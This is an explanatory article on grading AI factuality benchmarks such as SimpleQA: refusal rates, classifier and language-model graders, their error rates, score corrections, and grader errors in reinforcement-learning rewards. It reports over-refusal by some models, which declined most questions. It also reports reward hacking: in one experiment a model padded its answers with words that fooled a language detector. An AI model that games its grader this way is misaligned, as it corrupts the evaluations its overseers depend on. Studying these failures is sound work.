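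*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind AA-Omniscience, cites the incentive to guess as one reason the test penalises wrong answers. Scores range from −100 to 100, and Jackson and colleagues found that only three models scored above zero when the test launched, the best at 4.8.

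Training experiments support the claim that rewards change how often a model declines to answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that gave full credit for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty and none for a wrong answer. The model had rarely declined before this training, but afterwards it declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, while its accuracy on all questions fell by less than 15% in relative terms. A test that counts refusals as wrong would show only the drop in overall accuracy. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

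These experiments don't show how much leaderboards influence developers. Developers compete on largely the same leaderboards, yet their models decline to answer at very different rates, so other priorities must matter too.

### Epoch AI's instruction to guess

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs SimpleQA Verified on many models and reports the share of questions each one answers correctly. According to its page *SimpleQA Verified*, when the prompt contained only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the 1,000 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. At those rates, Haiku couldn't have scored above 18% or Sonnet above 36%, even if every answer they gave had been correct.

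On August 27, 2026, Epoch AI began adding an instruction after each question, as Generality Labs had recommended. The instruction opens with "This is a guessing game, not a test." Next come statements that a wrong answer carries no penalty and that an uncertain guess is far more useful than "I don't know". The instruction ends with "Give your single best guess."

Epoch AI chose the wording of the instruction by testing nine candidates, along with the bare question, on all 1,000 questions with 12 models. With the chosen instruction, the models it re-evaluated declined to answer under 1% of questions on average, down from 15%. Epoch AI retired the scores it had measured without the instruction.

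The new scores compare more fairly how many facts each model can produce, because they no longer depend much on how readily a model declines to answer. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the prompt stated that only correct answers earned credit, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 0.71. Claude's reluctance to guess therefore accounted for about a quarter of the original gap between them.

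The instruction also makes the choice between accuracy and the F-score almost irrelevant. Epoch AI reports accuracy because it is easier to interpret, whereas Haas and colleagues use the F-score. The F-score is 1.47 times the accuracy for a model that declines 64% of the questions, but only half a percent higher than the accuracy for one that declines 1%.

But the new scores no longer measure whether models "know what they know", which Wei and colleagues partly designed SimpleQA to test. They describe the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible and declines when it isn't confident. When told to guess, a model that would normally decline gets the same zero for a wrong answer as one that would normally invent an answer. The wrong answers also don't show how often a model misleads its users, because the prompt asked for guesses. Some correct answers will be lucky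 guesses, especially when a question has few plausible answers.

An evaluator can run the test twice, once with the bare question and once with an instruction to guess. The first run measures how often the model gives a wrong answer without being told to guess, and the second measures how much it can recall. Comparing the two also shows whether the model declined the right questions. If it gets 40% of the declined questions right when told to guess, it was probably too cautious, but if it gets 5% right, most of its refusals prevented wrong answers.

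## Language models as graders, and their own errors

String comparison cannot determine whether "July 4, 1959 or July 4, 1960, but more likely 1960" commits to a date. Applying rules about hedges, precision and extra detail requires a grader that interprets the response together with the question, either a small classifier trained on human judgements or a large language model with written instructions. Both reject far fewer correct answers than exact match, but they also accept some wrong answers that exact match would reject.

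### BEM, a classifier trained on pairs of answers

*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) describes BEM ("BERT matching"), a classifier trained to decide whether an answer can replace the reference answer. The paper defines an answer as a valid replacement if it keeps all the relevant information in the reference and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous.

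This relation works in only one direction. "July 4, 1960" can stand in for "1960", but not the reverse, because "1960" omits the month and day. The relation also depends on the question. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" when the question asks what types of teachers are retiring, because the question already contains the missing word.

They built the classifier in three steps:

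1. They had reading-comprehension models answer questions from SQuAD and kept the answers that didn't match a reference. For the training questions they used five models, each of which answered only the fifth of the data it had not trained on.
2. Raters saw the question, the passage, the reference and the model's answer. They first said whether the answer was completely different. If it wasn't, they said whether it conveyed at least the same information without misleading or superfluous additions. A pair counted as equivalent if the replies were "no" and then "yes".
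3. They trained BERT-Base, a small language model, on 9,090 of these ratings to predict the verdict.

To grade a new answer, an evaluator gives the classifier the question, the reference answer and the new answer. The classifier returns a score, which the evaluator converts into a verdict using a cut-off.

The raters called 55% of the non-matching pairs equivalent, and two ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time. Bulian and colleagues expected a small model to be enough because comparing an answer with a known correct one is easier than answering the question. But they trained BEM, their small model, on answers that other models had copied out of a passage, which is not how chatbots write answers.

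### PEDANTS, a smaller classifier with quiz rules

Li and colleagues wanted a grader that runs on an ordinary processor. They took 200 pairs on which BEM and people disagreed, and looked in the rulebooks of quiz competitions, including *Jeopardy!*, for rules that would settle them. They ended up with seven rules, which cover aliases, exact dates and numbers, answers with less detail, answers with more detail, answers with the same meaning, irrelevant or inaccurate additions, and correct answers missing from the list.

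Their classifier, PEDANTS, grades an answer as follows:

1. It predicts the type of question: who, what, when, where, which, why or how.
2. It predicts which of the seven rules applies.
3. It calculates the word overlap between answer and reference (token F1, precision and recall).
4. It combines all this with information about the particular words in a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability.

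The same overlap can therefore lead to different verdicts, as in the earlier pairs about Joe Biden's name and the date he took office.

For training, Li and colleagues combined the 9,090 BEM pairs with new examples that GPT-4 generated from a few handwritten ones and then checked. The trained model takes up 5 MB, but its vocabulary is small. It doesn't link "cold" with "chilly", and for words missing from its training data, it relies on little more than word overlap.

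### A prompted language model

SimpleQA uses a general-purpose language model as its grader, without training it for the task. A program inserts the question, the reference answer and the response into a fixed prompt and sends it to the model. The 963-word prompt gives examples of correct, incorrect and "not attempted" responses with reasons, followed by special rules. The model replies with A, B or C, which the program converts into a grade.

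An evaluator can change how such a grader scores answers by editing a sentence in its prompt. Wei and colleagues tell theirs to accept typing errors in names, so "Hyoong Won Choong" is marked correct when the answer is "Hyung Won Chung". The human graders in Wang and colleagues' study had to mark misspellings wrong. Neither rule is unreasonable, but they would give the same misspelled answer different scores.

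### Accuracy and cost

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* has the most useful comparison, because it tests these designs on the same answers and reports the two kinds of error separately. Five older systems, including GPT-4 and Bing's chatbot, produced the answers to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Two annotators looked up the facts for 400 answers without seeing the references, and a third settled 44 disagreements. That left 272 correct answers and 112 incorrect ones, which the researchers weighted to represent a sample of 998.

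| Grader | Average credit for wrong answers | Average credit withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| Token F1 | 6.9% | 66.6% |
| Search for the reference in the response | 5.8% | 28.4% |
| BEM | 39.5% | 15.3% |
| PEDANTS | 31.8% | 16.4% |
| Language model, correct or incorrect | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| Language model, five-point scale | 7.1% | 16.1% |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% |

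These are the rates of false passes and false failures for graders that only pass or fail an answer. The language model was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a 2026 model, with reasoning mode on.

BEM and PEDANTS withhold much less credit from correct answers than exact match does, but they give wrong answers at least about a third of full credit, which would greatly inflate the score of a model that is often wrong. Li and colleagues had found that PEDANTS agreed with people about as well as GPT-4 did, but the people they hired judged answers by the same seven rules that PEDANTS had learned.

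The language model's 19.8% looks surprisingly high for a 2026 grader. Much of it arises because the annotators judged answers by the facts, while the grader had only the reference list. About 30% of the answers that the dataset's own labels mark incorrect were factually correct. In earlier development data, the same kind of grader marked 66 correct answers wrong and 5 wrong answers correct, out of 624, and most of the 66 involved incomplete references.

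FactForm, the study's own proposal, searches Wikipedia using only the question, summarises the evidence in a note, and has a language model fill in a fixed form that a program then scores. If the answer matches a reference, the program doesn't use the note. FactForm marks correct answers wrong less than half as often as the pass-or-fail grader, but it gives wrong answers more credit. The researchers had an interest in FactForm doing well, though they set the criteria for success before anyone labelled the answers.

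In 2024, Li and colleagues measured how long it takes to grade 10,000 answers. Exact match took 3 seconds and PEDANTS one minute, both on an ordinary processor. A classifier like BEM took 5 minutes on a graphics card. GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost about $120. At that rate, grading one model on all of SimpleQA would take an hour and cost about $52, which is affordable for a published result. Time and cost matter more during training, when grading is repeated. Grading 10,000 answers after each of three passes through the data, for three candidate models, would take GPT-4 21 hours and PEDANTS nine minutes.

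A grader that takes longer to run isn't necessarily more accurate. Prometheus 2, an open model trained specifically to evaluate text, took nearly 19 hours to grade the 10,000 answers and sometimes rejected "No." when the reference was "No".

Li and colleagues examined 45 *Jeopardy!* answers on which all their automatic graders disagreed with the experts. One clue was about a capital that the anarchist Kropotkin had written about in a 19th-century encyclopedia entry. The stored answer was Moscow, but the show's panel also accepted Saint Petersburg, which was Russia's capital at the time.

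### Exact match first, then a model

As with Inspect's `cascade` function, an evaluator can save money by running exact match first and paying for a model only when it fails. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, an October 2026 paper on training AI agents, grade two sets of search questions this way:

1. A program compares the extracted answer with the list of references.
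2. If they match, the answer is correct and grading ends.
3. If they don't match, and the response contains an answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna receives the question, the references, the full response and the extracted answer.
4. The model writes one to three sentences of analysis and ends with "CORRECT" or "INCORRECT".

The prompt tells the model to accept aliases and "a different but correct level of specificity". The answer "1960" would fail the first stage against the reference "July 4, 1960" but could pass the second.

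The second stage can only turn failures into passes. Suppose exact match accepts a share *f* of the wrong answers, and the model accepts a share *g* of the wrong answers that remain. The combined rate of false passes is

*f* + (1 − *f*)*g*

which is never lower than *f*, however good the model is. For false failures, let exact match reject a share *m* of the correct answers and the model reject a share *h* of those. The combined rate is *m* × *h*. With *f* = 2%, *g* = 3%, *m* = 40% and *h* = 10%, the two stages together wrongly reject only 4% of correct answers but wrongly accept 4.9% of wrong ones.

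Exact match accepts few wrong answers, and those it does accept tend to have causes that a second check could catch, such as deleted decimal points and faulty references. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, about 4% of the answers labeled correct in the dataset were factually wrong.

Sending the matches to the grading model as well would catch some of these errors, but it would give up the saving. Reading a sample of the matches is cheaper. The saving also depends on how the tested model writes its answers. In that study, exact match accepted only 18% of the correct answers, so the other 82% would have gone to the grading model anyway.

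### How SimpleQA's authors checked their grader

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 for each of the three grades, and disagreed with the grader on two. They describe this as practical experience, not a formal study. If the 300 were a random sample, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be from 0.1% to 2.4%. But the sample wasn't quite random, because real models don't produce the three grades in equal numbers. The total of two disagreements also doesn't distinguish false passes from false failures.

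Another check was meant to test the questions but revealed more about the grader. After two people had agreed on every reference answer, a third person answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The grader marked 944 answers correct and 56 incorrect, and Wei and colleagues reviewed all 56 by hand.

| Reason for the "incorrect" grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| False failure by the grader | 15 |
| Incomplete answer, such as only a year when the question asked for month and year | 7 |
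| The person's answer contradicted the source they cited | 6 |
| Problem with the question or reference | 28 |

The person had therefore made a clear mistake in only 13 of the 56 cases. The 28 faulty items included a question that didn't specify driving or flying distance, and one that asked for the year an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, though it showed the car in both 2014 and 2015.

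The 15 false failures are 27% of the grader's rejections but only about 1.6% of the correct answers (15 out of 959, if all 944 passes were right). Nobody checked the passes, so this exercise doesn't show how often the grader accepted wrong answers. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this limitation when they estimate that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty "assuming no false positives" from the grader.

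Rejecting the seven incomplete answers was correct under the test's rules. A person who writes "2018" when asked for a month and year may know the month, but the question was clear. Human answers like these also tend to be short, so a grader that handles them well may do worse on a chatbot's paragraph-long answer.

### Grading the same response ten times

Haas and colleagues had SimpleQA's grader judge each response ten times at a temperature of 2.0, a setting that makes a language model choose less likely words more often. A clear-cut response should still get the same grade nearly every time. The responses whose grades varied most fell into four patterns.

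| Pattern | Example | What the grades disagreed about |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with extra information or a correction to the question | Names the right governor of Assam, then adds that his term ran a year longer than the question implied | Correct or incorrect |
| Approximately correct number | 180 stars per hour, where the reference is 200 | Correct or incorrect |
| Claim that the information doesn't exist or is hard to find | Says it can't find a Colombian footballer in the databases it has access to | Attempted or not |
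| Soft refusal, hedge or pushback | Says a television series never gives the exact number of years | Attempted or not |

The changes that followed, such as written ranges for numbers and a rule about committing to one candidate, lengthened the prompt to 1,124 words.

This method finds ambiguous rules with little human effort, because people read only the responses that the grader scores least consistently. It can't find errors that the grader makes every time. If a grader accepts "1960" for "July 4, 1960" ten times out of ten, no person reviews that response, even if the test's rules require the full date.

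### The "unknown" grade and averaged grades in FACTS

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) adapts SimpleQA's grading for a Google test of 2,104 questions that models answer from memory. It adds a fourth grade, "unknown", for cases where the grader can't determine whether the response and the reference agree. The paper reports that adding this grade improved the grader's already high accuracy, but gives no figure.

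Each response gets three separate grades from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its score is their average. If two of the grades are "correct" and the third is "unknown", the response contributes two thirds of a point to accuracy. Averaging reduces the effect of random changes between runs, but it doesn't correct an error that the grader makes all three times.

Google's models took the top two places on this test, and a Google grader could have favoured them. Cheng and colleagues compared Gemini's grades with those of a panel that combined one grade each from Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4. The rankings stayed the same, and they kept the single grader for simplicity. This is fairly good evidence against strong favouritism, though Gemini still supplied a third of the panel's grades.

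An "unknown" grade also lowers the headline score, which counts only "correct" grades. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, earlier graders could return "cannot judge", and 79% to 89% of the answers that received this grade were correct. The grade was also among the least repeatable. If the FACTS grader behaves similarly, most of its "unknown" grades count correct answers as failures. If there are only a few, an evaluator could have a person grade those answers instead.

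### Separate error rates in other 2026 studies

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a paper on answering questions about statutes, compared a model grader's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with human verdicts. Both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%. The grader rejected 10.8% that people accepted, and accepted 0.9% that people rejected. It therefore scored GPT-4o at 62.1%, while people scored it at 72.0%. Some of the answers it wrongly rejected agreed with the facts but were less specific than the official answer, the same dispute as over "1960".

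In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, as a grader on 473 answers written for the test. Some of the correct answers used different notation or had added zeros, and some of the wrong ones were whole numbers that were off by one. The grader rejected no correct answers and accepted three wrong ones, all of them empty. Model graders can be induced to accept empty answers.

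The table puts these results beside the earlier ones. The first and third rows are calculated from the published counts or percentages.

| Answers graded | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A person's answers to SimpleQA questions | 1.6% | Not checked |
| Older systems' answers, judged by the facts | 19.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o's answers about statutes | 15.0% | 3.2% |
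| Constructed answers to science and mathematics questions | 0% (of 197) | 1.1% (of 276) |

Whenever both rates are available for natural responses, the grader is too strict more often than too lenient. The constructed cases show that a small model can handle notation, but they include no paraphrases or long explanations. Gupta and colleagues also compared the grader with a simple program on 72 real outputs that named or copied a multiple-choice option, and the two agreed on all of them. Another 33 outputs were free text, which the program couldn't check.

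### A grader that trusts its own belief

A language model often has its own answer, right or wrong, to the question it is grading. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether this interferes with comparing a response to the reference. They replaced correct references with wrong ones and wrote two responses to each question, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. A grader that follows its instructions should accept the response that matches the reference it is given.

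The study tested 13 graders on four datasets. The table shows the graders' accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacement was a random answer of the same general type.

| Grader | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning mode | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

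Half of the responses matched the replaced reference, so a grader that rejected everything would score 50%. GPT-4o scored no higher. Llama scored 36.2%, so it must have accepted at least 28% of the responses that contradicted the reference it had been given.

Two further results suggest that the grader's own knowledge causes the problem. The gap almost disappeared when Lee and colleagues replaced the original reference with a model's own, different answer to the question. The failures were also worse when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. Larger models weren't reliably better, and neither detailed instructions nor worked examples fixed the problem.

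Random replacements are an extreme test, since few real reference answers are absurd. When the replacements were plausible wrong answers, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell less, but still substantially, to 77.1%. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset, so these results are mainly a reason to avoid older or smaller graders.

Whether a grader errs by following what it learned in training over the reference answer depends on what the evaluator wants. If the reference is out of date, a grader that overrules it may be right about the facts. But it will also overrule good references on questions about obscure subjects, where its training is less reliable, and these make up most of tests such as SimpleQA. If the grader and the tested model learned the same false claim, the grader could also pass a wrong answer. If the evaluator wants answers judged by the facts, giving the grader evidence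 is safer than relying on its training. In the development data for FactForm, the dataset's labels marked 26 factually correct answers as incorrect. Graders that were given only the references gave these answers 29% to 34% of full credit on average, and graders that also had retrieved facts gave them 65% to 78%.

### Long answers that contain errors

Under some graders' rules, a long response that includes the right date passes even if it also makes several false statements. For example, "July 4, 1960, after Alaska became a state" passes under the SimpleQA Verified prompt because the false detail doesn't contradict the reference. The PEDANTS rules would fail it for the inaccurate addition.

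Graders also miss errors they are instructed to find. In another part of FACTS, models write detailed answers to questions about images, and the grader checks for contradictions with a list of facts, common knowledge or the image itself. Cheng and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of people who had checked the answers sentence by sentence. The grader found 78% of the contradictions that people had marked, and 63% of the contradictions it reported were real. This task is harder than comparing a date with a reference, so these rates don't apply to short answers. But they suggest that evaluators shouldn't assume every sentence in a long response is correct because the response passed.

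Extracting the direct answer and grading only that would keep the surrounding text from influencing the verdict, but it risks extracting the wrong part.

### Changing the grader or its prompt

In the comparison by Kamalloo and colleagues, replacing InstructGPT with GPT-4 as the grader lowered one model's score by more than eight points. The prompt can also affect the score. In the comparison that includes FactForm, DeepSeek graded the same answers with a pass-or-fail prompt and with a five-point scale. At the error rates found for each prompt, a model that is right 70% of the time would score 57.0% with the pass-or-fail prompt and 60.9% with the five-point scale. Ko and colleagues' rewritten rules for refusals changed far more individual verdicts than this change of prompt did.

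Running the same grader twice with the same prompt made little difference by comparison. The pass-or-fail verdicts differed on about 1.8% of answers, and these changes largely cancel out in a large test.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. Li and colleagues warn that periodic updates to GPT-4 alter its output, so scores from different months may not be comparable. Haas and colleagues avoid this problem by using a dated version, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, to grade both SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified. This works until the developer withdraws that version. Before then, an evaluator who has kept the tested models' responses can grade them with both the old grader and its replacement, and read the ones where the verdicts differ.

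## How false failures change scores and rankings

Anyone who knows how often a grader accepts correct and wrong answers can work out what score it will report. Suppose a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly. The grader accepts a share *s* of those correct answers, its acceptance rate, and a share *f* of the wrong ones, its false-pass rate. The correct answers add *sa* to the score and the wrong ones add *f*(1 − *a*), so the measured score is

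*q* = *sa* + *f*(1 − *a*)

For exact match, the sample from Adlakha and colleagues gives *s* = 0.22 and *f* = 0.004. At those rates, a model that is right 70% of the time scores

0.22 × 0.70 + 0.004 × 0.30 = 0.155

A model with a true accuracy of 70% therefore scores about 15.5%. Each point of true accuracy adds only *s* − *f* = 0.216 points to the score, so a model that improves from 70% to 80% gains 2.2 points.

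Solving the formula for *a* gives an estimate of the true accuracy:

*a* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this correction for estimating how common something is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to model graders.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *s* − *f* is small, because the correction divides any error in the score by that difference. With the exact-match rates above, a chance error of one point in the score becomes an error of 4.6 points in the estimate. With *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.03, it becomes 1.1 points.

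False passes also narrow the gaps between scores by raising the low ones. In the comparison that included FactForm, the classifier BEM gave wrong answers 39.5% of full credit and correct ones 84.7%. At those rates, a model that is right half the time would score 62% and one that is right 90% of the time would score 80%, so a gap of 40 points would shrink to 18.

### Acceptance rates differ between models

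The correction needs the error rates for the particular model, and these depend on how the model writes its answers. The Natural Questions scores from Kamalloo and colleagues show how much they vary. If we ignore false passes, the acceptance rate is the exact-match score divided by the score after people re-graded the answers. (The re-grading only added answers to the reference lists, so it couldn't have revealed false passes anyway.)

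| System | Exact match | Implied acceptance rate | Corrected with DPR's rate | Graded by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6% | 18% | 16.1% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9% | 45% | 43.4% | 75.8% |
| FiD-KD | 50.8% | 69% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73% | 68.2% | 73.1% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 78% | 58.8% | 58.8% |

The ten systems that searched Wikipedia all have acceptance rates between 69% and 78%, so a single correction would work fairly well for them, but not for InstructGPT. Correcting the zero-shot version's score with DPR's rate leaves it 55 points below its human score, and correcting DPR's score with the zero-shot rate gives an impossible accuracy of 260%.

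*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes the grader has the same error rates for all of them. Exact match clearly violates this assumption. A model grader may come closer to meeting it because it is less sensitive to wording, but an evaluator would have to check.

### How a better model can rank lower

When false passes are rare, a model's score is roughly its accuracy times its acceptance rate (the share of its correct answers that are marked correct). A more accurate model can therefore score below a less accurate one if its acceptance rate is low enough. In an extreme case, few-shot InstructGPT had an acceptance rate of 45%, so it would have scored only about 45% even if it had answered every question correctly. That is slightly below the 45.9% that DPR scored with 59% of its answers correct.

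Kamalloo and colleagues compared whole rankings using Kendall's τ, which is based on how many pairs of systems two rankings put in the same order. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

| Grader | Kendall's τ with human grading |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.23 |
| Token F1 | 0.37 |
| BEM | 0.70 |
| InstructGPT | 0.75 |

In the published scores for twelve systems, exact match puts 39 of the 66 pairs in the same order as human judgments and reverses 24. The other three are ties. Of the 24 reversals, 17 involve one of the two InstructGPT versions. Without those two versions, τ would be about 0.66. Exact match was therefore a fairly good way to rank systems that wrote in a similar style, which was the usual comparison before chatbots.

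BEM and InstructGPT still ranked an important pair in the wrong order. Both scored zero-shot InstructGPT above the few-shot version, by 4 and 9 points respectively, while human graders scored the few-shot version about 4 points higher. Kamalloo and colleagues attribute this to wrong zero-shot answers that the two automatic graders accepted. With only 301 questions, though, the order of two systems four points apart is uncertain, so the correlations are rough too.

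Adlakha and colleagues' results on the full set of Natural Questions contain an even larger reversal. Llama-2 came last of five systems on exact match (0.6%) but first on recall (59.3%), which is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response. FiD, a much smaller model trained on that dataset, came first on exact match (46.6%) but had a recall of 54.5%. Recall agreed with human judgements of individual responses much better than exact match did. However, it doesn't penalise length, so a long response can contain words from the reference by chance, and Llama-2's lead of about five points may not be real.

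### Small errors near a perfect score

A grader that wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers has little effect on the score of a model that is right half the time, but those rejections can make up most of the reported failures of a nearly perfect model. The table assumes *s* = 0.99 and no false passes.

| True accuracy | Measured score | Share of failures that are the grader's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
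| 50% | 49.5% | 1% |
| 90% | 89.1% | 8% |
| 99% | 98.0% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 98.9% | 91% |

The model in the last row makes a tenth as many errors as the model above it, but the reported failure rate falls only from 2.0% to 1.1%.

The problem is worse in tests that require a model to succeed every time. Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tests 18 models on elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original prompt and three close variants. Each model answered every prompt six times.

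The main score estimates how often a model would get 16 responses in a row right, four for each prompt in a family. If *c* of the six responses to a prompt are correct, the estimated chance that four random ones are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. This equals 1 for six correct responses, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. Multiplying the values for the four prompts gives the family's score. A single false failure among a family's 24 responses therefore cuts a perfect score from 1 to 1/3.

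GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of individual responses right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2%, a gap of 6.6 points. On families, they scored 92.4% and 63.0%, a gap of 29.4 points. Small differences in how individual responses are graded could likewise lead to larger differences in family scores.

### How a 1% error compounds

Suppose a model never makes a mistake, but the grader wrongly rejects 1% of its answers. The effect on a test like this depends on whether the grader's errors repeat.

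| Pattern of false failures | One response | Four responses to one prompt | 16 responses across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent for each response | 99% | 96.1% | 85.1% |
| Repeated for every response to a prompt | 99% | 99% | 96.1% |
| Repeated across the whole family | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The first row comes from 0.99⁴ and 0.99¹⁶. In the second row, each prompt either always passes or always fails, so the family's result is 0.99⁴, with one factor for each of the four prompts. The average score for single responses is the same in all three rows.

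Grader errors tend to repeat across answers to the same question, since a model usually writes those answers in much the same way. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied 24,998 mathematics prompts with eight responses each from a small Qwen model, and found a correlation of 0.53 between the grader's errors on responses to the same prompt. With that correlation, eight responses give about as much information about the error rate as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones. Part of the correlation may come from some prompts being harder than others, an effect Xin did not separate out.

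### The grader for Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade the responses, with the temperature set to 0 to make its verdicts as repeatable as possible. A program first removes the tested model's hidden reasoning. The grader then receives the question, the response and a reference answer or a list of criteria, and replies "Yes" or "No". It is instructed to accept "(B)" for "B", "ten" for "10" and "180 minutes" for "3 hours". The instructions include no rule for hedged answers, although some models often hedged in the responses that failed. Empty responses and refusals count as failures.

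To check for false failures, Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 read one failed response from each case in which a model had failed a prompt at least once. After weighting, it flagged about 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly correct or defensible, or about 0.3% of all 58,752 responses. The check did not cover responses marked correct. The reviewer was also one of the tested models, and people only spot-checked its labels.

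The 3% is an average that mostly reflects weaker models. Of the 5,552 answers marked wrong, about 1,018 came from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and about 73 from GPT-6.2 Astra. If the grader wrongly rejects 0.3% of every model's correct answers, around 10 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 73 failures (14%) are false, compared with under 1% of Flash-Lite's.

A false-failure rate of 0.3% would lower a perfect model's family score to 95.3% if the errors were independent, and to 98.8% if each error recurred in every response to the same prompt. GPT-6.2 Astra's results fit recurring errors better. It had a 97.9% chance of at least one success in four responses to a prompt and a 97.5% chance of four successes. Independent errors at this rate would make those figures differ by about 1.2 points, but they differ by only 0.4. Grading errors therefore probably lowered its family score by about one point rather than five.

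GPT-6.2 Astra failed nearly the same prompts every time. This could be because the model can't do those tasks or because the reference answers are wrong. Rerunning the test can't distinguish these causes, so someone has to read the responses.

### When the grader supplies the training reward

Developers also use graders to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several answers to each question and a grader gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. GRPO, a common version of this method, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

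Suppose four of a model's eight answers are correct. With perfect grading, each correct answer gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If the grader rejects two of the correct answers for their format, the two that pass get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Training then discourages those two correct answers as strongly as the wrong ones, and strongly encourages the format that passed. If the grader rejects all four, every answer has the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

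*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often rejected answers in mathematics were actually correct. Two language models judged 226,000 responses that a widely used rule-based grader had rejected. Both models called 38.5% of them correct, and a manual check of 200 of those found only one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, not of all responses as the paper's abstract states. Early in the training of Qwen2.5-7B, the rule-based grader marked every answer wrong for about 50% of the questions, while the language models did so for only 35%. So about 15% of the questions gave no useful training signal because of the grader.

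They then trained a small model to recheck the rejections. Using it in training raised Qwen2.5-7B's final average on four mathematics tests from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from one test with hard-to-grade answers, where the score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. The training questions were also known to cause false failures, so the gain would probably be smaller with an ordinary set. On the other hand, the rule-based grader scored the other three tests, which may have favoured the model trained with that grader.

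Models can also adapt to a grader's errors. When the artificial checker in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* rejected correct arithmetic answers that contained a common formatting mark, models stopped using the mark and eventually did about as well as with a perfect grader. In a more extreme experiment, the grader rejected every answer in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

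These models recovered because they could find a format that passed. If a grader rejects every answer in some subject, changing the format doesn't help, and the model can't learn that subject from the rewards. The pressure to change format can also differ by language. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) measures false failures separately for each language, because a high rate in one language trains the model to stop using its usual formatting in that language.

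A model that has learned a grader's preferred format will have more answers accepted on any later test with a similar grader, so its score can rise even if it answers no more questions correctly. Error rates measured before training also go out of date, so *Checking the Checkers* recommends reporting both rates, with their uncertainty, on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

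### How to audit a grader

An evaluator can estimate the error rates for each model by having people check some of the grader's verdicts:

1. Write down what counts as correct, including how precise a date must be and how to treat hedges.
2. For each model, draw a random sample of the responses that failed and another of the responses that passed.
3. Mix the samples and hide the model names and the grader's verdicts. Have two people judge every response independently and a third settle their disagreements.
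4. Calculate both error rates and the corrected accuracy, with confidence intervals.
5. Publish the responses, reference answers, grading prompt, grader version and all the verdicts.

Suppose a model scores 80% on a test of 4,000 questions, which gives 3,200 passes and 800 failures. The evaluator expects about 20% of the failures to be correct answers and wants to estimate that share to within 5 points, with 95% confidence. The sample needs

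*n* = 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² = 246

failures, so 250 is enough. The evaluator also samples 350 passes.

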